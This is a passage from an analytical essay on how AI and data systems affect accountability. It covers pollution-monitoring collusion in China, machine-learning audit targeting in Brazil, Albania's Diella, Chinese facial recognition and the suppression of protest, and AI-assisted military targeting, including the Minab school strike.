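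Age mattered here as well. The extra contracts appeared only where the city's party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still young enough to be promoted. The prospect of promotion led officials to clean up the air and also to corrupt the measurements, since either would improve their record.

The later cheating was on a much smaller scale than the under-reporting that automation had exposed, but it could still do real damage because the programme's estimated benefit was small. Fisman and colleagues roughly calculate that collusion cancelled between 65% and 130% of the average improvement in the more polluted cities that signed these contracts. The figure should not be applied to the whole country, since only 39% of the cities that did any business with the six firms hired their own monitor at some point.

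More capable software could help catch this kind of cheating. Fisman and colleagues found it by comparing ground readings, satellite estimates and government contracts, and the central government could run the same comparison routinely. The government could also have banned the firms from taking work in the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues know of no public discussion of such a ban, and guess that it might have discouraged firms from bidding.

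### Brazil: choosing whom to audit

Brazil, by contrast, had auditors willing to look for corruption, but too few to check all of its more than 5,500 municipalities. From 2003 the federal audit agency, the CGU, chose municipalities by lottery. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one chosen for a couple of weeks to examine how the mayor's administration had spent federal money. The CGU did about 200 audits a year, so a corrupt mayor had a good chance of never being audited.

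Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, tested whether a model could choose better. They gave it 797 categories of each municipality's budget and the results of past audits. The method, gradient boosting, builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On budgets it had not seen, the model correctly identified whether a municipality was corrupt 72% of the time. Given one corrupt and one clean municipality, it ranked the corrupt one as riskier in 77% of cases.

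Smart Check in Amsterdam was trained on files that staff had selected. Ash and colleagues had better data from the Brazilian lottery, which chose municipalities at random for professional auditors to examine. A mayor's reputation or party could not affect which municipalities were in the data, though the auditors could still have missed things.

#### Simulated gains

Ash and colleagues then simulated a policy of auditing the 203 municipalities with the highest predicted risk each year, the same number as were actually audited in an average year. This policy would have audited some parties' mayors more than others, so they also simulated a version that audits every major party's municipalities at the same rate.

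| | Lottery | Highest risk | Highest risk, equal across parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of audited municipalities that are corrupt | 46.6% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Share of corrupt municipalities audited each year | 3.7% | 6.7% | 6.6% |

Targeting would therefore catch almost twice as many corrupt municipalities for the same number of audits. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2025), the published version, reports the same result. Requiring the targeting to be politically neutral would reduce this gain very little. But the second row shows that even with targeting, more than 93% of corrupt municipalities would escape an audit in any given year.

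Under the lottery, every corrupt mayor has some chance of an audit, but if the agency audits only the top of a ranking, a mayor who keeps the budget looking ordinary has almost no chance of one. Ash and colleagues expect officials to adapt this way once they learn about the targeting, and they recommend keeping some random audits. These would also supply fresh, unselected data for retraining the model.

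The simulation assumes that the agency wants to find corruption. In a footnote, Ash and colleagues calculate what would happen if the agency tried to avoid finding it by auditing the municipalities with the lowest predicted risk. Only 3% of its audits would find corruption, and it could truthfully report that it had carried out all 203. A public lottery is crude but hard to rig. An agency that switches to a model loses that protection unless outsiders can check how it uses the scores.

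#### What real audits did

The observed results come from lottery audits, not targeted ones. Where auditors found corruption, the model's estimate of corruption in the municipality's later budgets fell by about 18 percentage points on average, roughly half its earlier level. The estimate did not change where they found none. The drop was larger where the mayor had won by a narrow margin, which suggests that mayors feared the voters. But because the drop is measured by the model's own predictions, some of it may reflect mayors switching to forms of corruption that the model cannot detect.

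According to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, from the Brazilian university IDP, the agency published the audit reports online and sent them to the federal court of accounts, the federal police and the municipal legislature. A mayor with friends on the council or in the police would still have to worry about the other recipients and the next election, whereas a nurse in Udaipur needed only the goodwill of the local health officials.

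*Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* also finds a wide gap in Pakistan between what the government does and what a model might achieve. The country's actual audits lost about $1,700 each in net revenue, while audits chosen by an algorithm would have gained about $2,800 each, though that gain is also simulated. The study adds that an agency should not simply pick the cases that would recover the most money immediately, because deterring future evasion is worth more.

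### Albania: a minister made of software

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet as minister for public procurement. Until then it had been a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama promised it would make public tenders "100% free of corruption".

The idea has some appeal because software can't benefit from a bribe and has no relatives in the construction business to favor. In the terms used above, Albania proposed replacing the agent rather than watching it more closely.

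AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, runs the Albanian government's information technology and buys much of it. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors obtained house arrest for its director and deputy director, whom they suspect of rigging tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. This critic's accusation goes further than the prosecutors' case, since Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders.

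The investigation widened in 2026. Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, which relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, refers in its headline to hostage-taking and bribes in wine boxes, which are also allegations. Ergys Agasi, a businessman and a suspect in the case, was arrested in August. According to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), his arrest drew attention to allegations that go beyond procurement. No conviction in the AKSHI case seems to have been reported by early December 2026, and everyone named in it is entitled to the presumption of innocence.

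In August 2026, almost a year after the appointment, the government had still not defined Diella's role in judging tenders. The case so far is better evidence about Rama's promise than about the technology, which has hardly been tested. A test would compare prices and the number of bidders on tenders judged by Diella with those on similar tenders judged by officials.

Even if the software judged bids impartially, people could still cheat in several ways. If an official writes a tender so that only one company can meet the conditions, the software will correctly choose that company. If someone threatens or pays rivals to stay away, there will be only one bid to judge. Companies may also learn to write documents that the software scores highly, much as Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to tailor reports to the language models that read them. Someone also has to maintain the system, presumably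 AKSHI or another agency under the same government.

A more capable system might notice some of this, such as the same three companies taking turns winning, but it would then have to report it to somebody. Albania has prosecutors who bring cases against senior people, but they sometimes need parliament's approval to proceed. Tirana Times' *Albania’s Former Deputy Prime Minister Faces Corruption Charges* (2026) reports that parliament refused to authorise the arrest of Belinda Balluku, a former deputy prime minister, in a separate corruption case. Prosecutors have since expanded that case. She has not been convicted, and parliament may have had proper reasons to refuse, but its vote shows that the effect of evidence against a senior official can depend on politicians.

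### Who receives the evidence

The four examples differ more in who received the information than in how advanced the machine was.

| | Whose conduct | Who receives the evidence | Whether they acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udaipur | Nurses | District health officials | For some months, then they excused the absences |
| China | City leaders | Central government, and the public online | Yes, through promotions, though some cities influenced the monitoring firms |
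| Brazil | Mayors | Voters, police, court of accounts, municipal legislature | Corruption fell after lottery audits that found it; targeted audits are simulated |
| Albania | Officials who award contracts | Not yet defined | No results from Diella to act on |

The Chinese and Brazilian examples support the repair view, at least in part. The central government in Beijing and the auditors in Brasília wanted information they lacked, and more accurate stations and better selection of audits gave or would give them information they could use. The nurses' scheme fits the fixed-incentives view, because the health officials had the information and preferred not to use it. U4's overview, *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, lists weak institutional capacity among the main obstacles, along with poor data and opaque algorithms. Weak capacity doesn't explain the failure in Udaipur,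 because docking a nurse's pay takes very little capacity and the officials had done it at the start.

What was measured also mattered. The time clocks recorded attendance, which is useful only if patients come and the nurse treats them well, while the Chinese monitors recorded pollution itself, which people wanted reduced. A mayor could choose how to reduce it, and a satellite could check the result. Few public services have outcomes that are so easy to measure from outside. Software that reads case files or listens to consultations might make more of them measurable, but it would also let supervisors see much more about the people being served.

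The public had more power to act on the results in Brazil, where voters could read an audit report and vote the mayor out. Residents of a Chinese city can look up the air quality and buy a mask, but the central government, which also monitors the residents, decides what a mayor must do to be promoted.

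## Facial recognition and protest in China

Chinese voters cannot remove their national leaders, so protest is one of the few ways residents can punish officials for a bad decision. Beijing judges local officials partly by how well they prevent disorder, so a protest outside a government office can damage an official's career. An official can respond by dealing with the grievance or by stopping people from gathering. The hope of promotion that led some mayors to clean the air can also lead them to stop people from gathering.

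Facial recognition makes that option easier. It compares faces on camera with stored photographs, so police can find out who attended a protest or follow someone they already suspect. The better the technology works, the less power people with a grievance have over officials.

### Unrest and purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest and whether the technology reduces later unrest. They identified 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. The episodes included protests, threats of boycotts, and public demands for things such as material aid or a change of policy.

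To measure purchases, the researchers used the finance ministry's records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched these against a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

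The researchers then compared prefectures, which are usually a city and its surrounding countryside, from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so police were probably reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

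Unrest and purchases might still rise together for some other reason. A local boom, for example, could cause disputes and also fill the police budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest that had an unrelated cause, and used the weather:

1. They took 18 daily measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind, from the weather station nearest each prefecture.
2. They combined these with one another and with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day, since weather matters little when nobody is planning to protest.
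3. A statistical method called LASSO, which discards weak predictors, selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest.
4. They added up the predictions for each quarter and tested whether predicted unrest also led to purchases.

It did, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the method splits the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to that of the simple comparison. Weather alone hardly predicted local unrest. The predictions worked only when weather was combined with unrest elsewhere, so they depend on national politics as well as weather.

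### Did the technology reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China by measuring how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest. Simply comparing prefectures with more and less facial recognition would not show its effect, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Favourable weather increased unrest everywhere, but by less where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The reduction was about half when police had also bought cameras, but cameras alone made no difference.

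The one-quarter figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no reduction to about a half in the simplest version of the analysis. Prefectures also chose how much facial recognition to buy, so something else about the heavy buyers might have kept people from protesting. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, and the result barely changed when the researchers accounted for police hiring. These checks make generally good government or a larger police force unlikely explanations, but they can't rule out every other kind of repression that police might have increased at the same time.

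The method also measures only the extra unrest that good weather brings. When the weather was worse than average, prefectures with a lot of facial recognition had about as much unrest as the others. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the technology is "effective in chilling unrest", but he and his colleagues say their findings do not mean China owes its stability mainly to AI.

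Censorship could have distorted the results if prefectures with more surveillance also kept more protests out of the news. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, are very similar to theirs. They also got similar results for protests, threats and demands, which should face different degrees of censorship. If these results are right, the technology reduced requests for material aid as well as more direct challenges to the authorities, so officials would hear less about ordinary problems they might have been willing to fix.

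Residents lost power here, which fits the power-shift view. The fixed-incentives view explains only why police bought the technology, since their superiors already wanted fewer protests.

### What the firms gained

The firms that sold to the police also developed more software. Beraja and colleagues studied firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with a lot of recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. A police contract gives a firm money, and often access to large government datasets that it can use to develop other products.

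Any government contract might have helped a firm, so the researchers also compared these firms with others that won their first contract in similarly restive places but from a body other than the police. The police contractors still produced four to ten more products, depending on the method. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting, although exporters were rare. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer, but the study covered only facial recognition, and the contracts may have drawn money and engineers away from other fields.

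Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts produce better software, and the software helps suppress the next round of unrest. Gomes (2026), in *AI-tocracy dynamics*, built a mathematical model of such a regime and found that harsh rule could accompany fast progress in AI only if surveillance was effective. If the government was bad at extracting data, harsher rule brought technological decline and lower output. This result comes from a model economy, and nobody has estimated whether China's surveillance is effective enough to meet the condition.

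### Language models in censorship and policing

The contract data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, before language models could read a suspect's messages or summarise a case file. More recent research describes what Chinese agencies and companies are buying and building, but does not measure the effect on protest.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from an Australian think tank, gives the most detailed account, based on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. Chinese law makes companies responsible for removing forbidden content from their own platforms. This has created a market in which Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell automated censorship to smaller firms. Their systems scan posts, flag likely violations and delete banned material within seconds. More than 100 job advertisements for censors suggest that the companies still needed people to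 make political and cultural judgments, though Ryan and colleagues expect better models to reduce that need.

The government also censors the models themselves. Under a national standard issued in 2025, developers must reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or undesirable", and must test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

Speaking a minority language used to give some people in China a little protection from surveillance. Commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly, because companies see little profit in such small markets. According to Ryan and colleagues, the state is now paying for models that can monitor text, audio and video in these languages. As in the worked model, more capable AI is removing a high cost that had protected people.

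AI may also make it practical to enforce laws that would otherwise need too many officials. A Chinese law on "ethnic unity", which took effect in the summer of 2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. This may be too strong, since governments used informers to enforce laws about private opinions long before AI, but informers are slow and need managing.

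Ryan and colleagues report that the government wants courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences as well as to draft routine documents. They warn that this could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. A lawyer can challenge a judge's reasoning, but may not be able to find out how software arrived at a recommended sentence.

Some of this work has used American models. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users also had ChatGPT draft promotional material explaining how the tool's results could go to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad.

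Chinese state media give a more favourable account. In *AI-empowered safety*, an article in *Beijing Review*, Ji (2026) reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. Residents benefit when crime falls, and surveillance may well have helped reduce it. But Ji does not compare places that had more AI with places that had less, and recorded cases can also fall because police change how they record them.

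### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI will disappoint rulers who expect it to predict opposition. Like Smart Check, a predictive system needs a threshold score above which officials act. A low threshold catches more opponents but also flags many people who pose no threat, which may anger them and their families. A high threshold avoids that anger but misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and say that better engineering cannot remove it.

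They give three reasons. First, active dissidents are rare, so most alarms will be false. Second, people adapt to surveillance by using code words, wearing masks or leaving their phones at home, which makes past data a poor guide. Third, officials and vendors distort the data. Local officials may hide incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have reasons to overstate how well the systems work.

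Having people check each alert would reduce the errors, but Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that alerts would then pile up faster than analysts could read them. They expect rulers to alternate between tightening controls around sensitive moments and loosening them abruptly after a backlash.

#### The health codes

Their main example is China's management of COVID-19. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or leave home. People whose codes wrongly turned red had to quarantine, often without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

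In 2022, after a corruption scandal led to a run on rural banks in Henan province, depositors planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their Covid health codes red to stop them. The health code app let officials confine particular people from a distance, officially for public health reasons. Better predictions of infections would not have helped the depositors, because the officials were not trying to predict infections.

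That November, protests against the lockdowns spread across the country. Many demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. On December 7 the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, while police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that surveillance designed to identify individuals worked poorly against a mass movement. But the lockdowns themselves also caused anger, and the economy was under strain, so it is unclear how much errors in the health codes contributed.

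Central leaders also have trouble finding out what local officials are doing with such systems. In a RAND study, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) describe AI as a "workaround" for a fragmented security bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has not managed to unify. They expect it to give the centre a better view but also to create new vulnerabilities. Beijing could check a mayor's air-quality readings against satellite data, but it has no similar way to check a local official's estimate of how many residents are disloyal.

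### How far accuracy changes the result

Anastasopoulos and Lian illustrate the problem of rare events with a system that is 99% accurate and a population in which one person in 10,000 is a real threat. They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic".

Suppose that accuracy means the same thing for both kinds of error, so a 99% accurate system flags 99% of its targets and clears 99% of everyone else. If r is the base rate and s is the accuracy, then

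share of flags that are correct = rs / [rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)].

In a population of one million with 100 targets, the results are:

| Accuracy | Targets flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 100 | 50% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that at 99% accuracy, almost everyone the police pursued would be a bystander. In a country of 1.4 billion, the system would wrongly flag 14 million people. At 99.99%, it would wrongly flag 140,000, and half of its flags would be correct. There would still be some trade-off between false positives and false negatives, but a large police force could investigate everyone flagged at 99.99% accuracy, which would be impossible at 99%.

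Police can also get this result without a 99.99% accurate system, by running a second test on everyone the first one flagged. If the second test is also 99% accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, about 98 targets and 100 bystanders would remain. Human analysts used to be the obvious second test, but they limited how many people police could check. A language model that reads each flagged person's messages could do much of that work. But independence is hard to achieve, because two systems that rely on the same faulty police file will make the same mistakes.

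Whether AI can achieve such accuracy depends on the task. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people whom police already suspect, and much less reliable at finding unknown threats among millions of ordinary citizens. A developer can test face matching on photographs of known people and correct the errors. Developers have no similar test for predicting who will join a protest, because people often decide late and their friends' actions influence them. Once police detain someone as a likely protester, nobody can find out whether that person would have stayed at home, so the system could be wrong most of the time without its owners noticing.

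Better AI therefore weakens the argument from rare events more than the arguments about adaptation and distorted data. Adaptation is only a partial defence, since people who leave their phones at home and avoid public posts are harder to detect but also find it harder to organise. The study by Beraja and colleagues contradicts the dilemma less directly than it might seem to, because it concerns facial recognition, which mainly identifies people, and the effect on unrest could come from the fear of being identified. Anastasopoulos and Lian think people overestimate what these systems can do and will fear them less as they see them fail.

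### When mistakes cost the ruler nothing

The dilemma exists only if false positives cost the ruler something. Suppose that missing a real opponent costs a ruler M, and detaining a bystander costs the ruler H, in protests, lost support or prison places. If r is now the chance that a flagged person is a real opponent, detention pays the ruler when

rM > (1 − r)H, or r > H / (H + M).

If H is zero, any chance at all is enough, so the ruler has no reason to pay for accuracy and no threshold to choose.

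Now let M be 1,000, and suppose the police detain either everyone the system flags or nobody. The table gives the number of bystanders they would detain in the same population of one million:

| Cost to the ruler of each wrongful detention | 99% accurate | 99.9% accurate | 99.99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| 50 | 0 | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | about 100 |

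In the top row, wrongful detentions do the ruler almost no harm, and better accuracy spares thousands of people. In the other rows, the ruler has to be careful, and better accuracy leads to more wrongful detentions because a system that was too unreliable to use becomes worth using. The example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates why the same improvement can help bystanders under one government and harm them under another. In every row, better accuracy also helps the police find the people they are looking for, many of whom may have done nothing except criticise the government.

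Xinjiang, the region in western China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, is close to the top row. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects data on residents' movements, medical records, utilities and communications. Sania and colleagues report that its cameras and data-collection software are advanced, but that simple rules rather than machine learning determined detentions. The indicators of criminality included emotions, facial expressions and changes in skin pores. A government that had to answer for wrongful detentions would have had a strong reason to check whether these signs actually indicated criminality.

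Companies still sell such products. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports from a police exhibition in Beijing that vendors were offering cameras they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". A buyer who faces no consequences for false positives may not care whether these claims are true.

Anastasopoulos and Lian would probably answer that H is never really zero, because people hide their anger and a ruler may mistake their silence for support until a crisis. The lockdown protests fit that argument, because the restrictions affected almost everyone, including the majority whose acceptance the government relies on. Mass detention of a minority is different, because its members have few ways to put pressure on the government and other citizens may not object on their behalf.

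Their own account of Iran also suggests that a ruler can survive a high H. The government installed cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women continued to defy it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. Surveillance failed to prevent the uprising, but that failure did not force the government to become more careful about whom it harmed. It stayed in power by having protesters shot, and the number of dead may have exceeded 30,000.

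Facial recognition that identifies protesters can also lower H. If wrongly detained people and their families are afraid to demonstrate, wrongful detentions do the ruler less harm, and a crude predictive system becomes more attractive. Beraja and colleagues' finding that surveillance reduces unrest is therefore a reason to doubt that the calibration dilemma will restrain the governments with the best surveillance.

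### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

If a crude system was enough in Xinjiang, the quality of the AI may matter less than who runs it and what they are allowed to do with the results. Sania and colleagues examined this by comparing six systems: the Xinjiang platform, facial recognition in the Moscow metro, police facial-recognition vans in Britain, a network of licence-plate cameras in the United States, Amsterdam's Smart Check and the Israeli army's Lavender. They followed each through ten stages, from original idea to current use, and looked for features that helped officials escape oversight, punish opponents or single out minorities.

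They found such features under every type of government and concluded that the features did not depend on highly capable models. Common ones were links between many databases, the use of civil records for policing, exemptions from the law, and safeguards that staff could ignore.

Moscow's facial recognition system, Sfera, began as a convenient way to pay metro fares. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Some past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had taken place. A Russian law of 2022 limits how organisations may handle biometric data but exempts law enforcement.

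In the United States, Flock Safety runs licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities for customers including police, businesses and homeowners' associations. Officers must record a reason for each search, but investigators found that many entries were too vague to audit. The company cannot detect abuse by its users, and so many parties share responsibility that a person wrongly stopped may not know whom to challenge. Britain has no specific law on police facial recognition, and outside auditors found that officers had wide discretion to decide when using it was proportionate.

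These cases support the view that a system's rules and who controls it matter a great deal, but they don't show that capability is unimportant. Sania and colleagues did not compare more and less capable versions of the same system. Authorities in Xinjiang could use the platform's crude rules to detain people, but police in the Moscow metro needed fairly accurate face matching to pick protesters out of a crowd of passengers. The sample of six systems, chosen partly because enough public information existed in English, is also too limited to establish how common these features are.

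The comparison covered features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that might prevent them for later research. It shows that Smart Check was the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled, but not which protections would have stopped the others. A court ruling alone was not enough in Russia. Police used the Moscow metro's cameras to identify Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019, and he took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2023 the court ruled that using facial recognition in this way, without strict legal safeguards, had violated his right to privacy, but Russia had stopped recognising the court's authority the year before.

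## Faster targeting in war: Maven and Lavender

A court did hear Nikolay Glukhin's case, although Russia no longer recognised that court. People whose homes are bombed by a foreign air force usually have no court to go to, even when the air force belongs to a democracy.

Software has made it much easier to produce lists of things and people to bomb. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. In Gaza, the Israeli army used Lavender, which reportedly rated how likely each resident was to be a militant.

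### From data to strike

The "kill chain" is the sequence from detecting a target to assessing the result of the attack, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine explains in *What is the kill chain*. Armies divide it up in different ways, but a simple version has six steps:

| Step | What software can do | What a person should check |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find vehicles, buildings and people in drone or satellite images | Whether the object is really there |
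| Identify | Combine images with radar, intercepted messages and older files | Whether the target is military and the information is current |
| Plan | Rank targets and suggest a weapon | How many civilians the strike is likely to kill |
| Approve | Present the file | Whether the strike is lawful and worth making |
| Strike | Guide the weapon | Whether civilians have arrived since approval |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | What the weapon hit and who died |

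Maven mainly speeds up the first three steps. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes software that detects objects in video and a single display that combines the results with other intelligence. American officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said Maven identified the most important targets in Iran and helped choose weapons for them.

In a military exercise, 20 soldiers using Maven handled as much targeting work as 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. In the worked model, cheaper processing led the agency to send claims that had not been worth sending before. Similarly, an army can use the saved labour to pursue doubtful targets that its analysts once had no time for.

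Errors can also build up as each algorithm passes its mistakes to the next, warns Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, who helped present its *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. If five programs work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time, and nobody catches the errors, the final result will be right only 77% of the time. Khlaaf adds that people tend to accept a recommendation without looking for other evidence, and a commander who sees only the finished file may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

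### Why armies rarely answer for a strike

The law of war requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. But not every honest mistake is a crime. To judge whether a mistake was honest, an outsider would need to see the intelligence, the software's output and the record of who approved the strike, all of which are usually secret.

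Even the use of AI can be secret. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first known civilian to die in air strikes that the United States acknowledged making with AI's help. Weeks after the strikes, which took place in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped find the targets. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later said it "did not know" whether it had.

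The victims also have no right of appeal, so q in the worked model is close to zero. A welfare agency can send a letter before it takes someone's money, but an air force cannot warn a target and wait for a reply. American law generally bars foreigners from claiming compensation for harm done in combat, so the military decides whether to pay.

That leaves armed forces to investigate themselves. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle,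 but this did not establish who was in it. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

A proposed treaty would not change this. In November 2026, countries at a United Nations conference were considering whether to start negotiating one on autonomous weapons. The UN definition covers only systems that both select a target and strike it, so it would leave out Maven, where a person approves the strike.

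Voters can punish leaders for a war as a whole. President Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that the war in Iran probably contributed to their party's defeat in the November 2026 midterm elections. But most voters will never hear about a particular building, so the threat of losing elections gives the military little reason to take more care over it.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A local prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 pupils. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, but parents had half an hour or less to collect their children.

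Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. By March 11, the U.S. military's preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible, according to officials cited by The New York Times (2026), and outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The military has said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

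*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) summarises press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Better AI would affect these causes differently. Software that compared old files with recent images and public websites could catch outdated intelligence. The school had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Better software might not help with ignored warnings, because somebody already had the information. Over-reliance could get worse as the software improves, because people who rarely see it make a mistake have less reason to check it.

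Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. This is consistent with the press reports if Maven correctly displayed a file that was years out of date. Even then, it would be unclear whether Palantir should have designed the system to flag old files, and whether the military had asked for that.

Less is known about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Maven reportedly ran at the time. Angelo (2026), in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, reported on its use in the attack, which came just after Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026) reported an allegation by Iran's ambassador to the UN that Palantir's and Anthropic's systems selected about 2,000 targets in four days, but Iran is a party to the war. The Next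 Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Claude might have summarised a report about the site, ranked the site against other targets or played no part in the strike.

#### An investigation without published findings

The public has learned little from the official investigation. The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, an American official told the Associated Press (2026), but more than 120 days later it had given no final account. In July, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (CNN, 2026) cited three sources who said the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded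 the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not released them as of November 26.

A UN mission found grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a person had made the final decision. If he is right, the strike was not fully automatic, but it remains unclear how much that person checked.

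*The New York Times* also documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health-care institutions in Iran. According to Airwars, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that none of the 38 cases other than Minab involved an American munition. He may be right, since Israel was also bombing Iran. But Cooper was clearing forces under his own command, and outsiders cannot examine the evidence he used.

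Nobody in the military seems to have gained from hitting the school. The strike wasted at least one expensive missile and embarrassed the government. Minab therefore looks more like an honest mistake than a profitable failure. Central Command tightened its procedures in response, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But the military had little reason to spend time and money looking for such mistakes in advance, and withholding the findings makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the new procedures address the cause.

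### One target every 86 seconds

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate does not measure how long anyone had to check each target.

Many teams can work on targets at the same time. Palantir's 2024 contract was to extend Maven to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). If 40 teams had shared the first day's targets and worked around the clock, each would have had about 58 minutes per target.

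Armies also prepare lists before a war starts. If the same 40 teams had worked ten hours a day for the previous 30 days, they could have spent 12 hours on each of the 1,000 targets. But a team with a long list might have spent ten seconds on some targets. Only the system's records could show how long people looked at each file, or whether they opened it.

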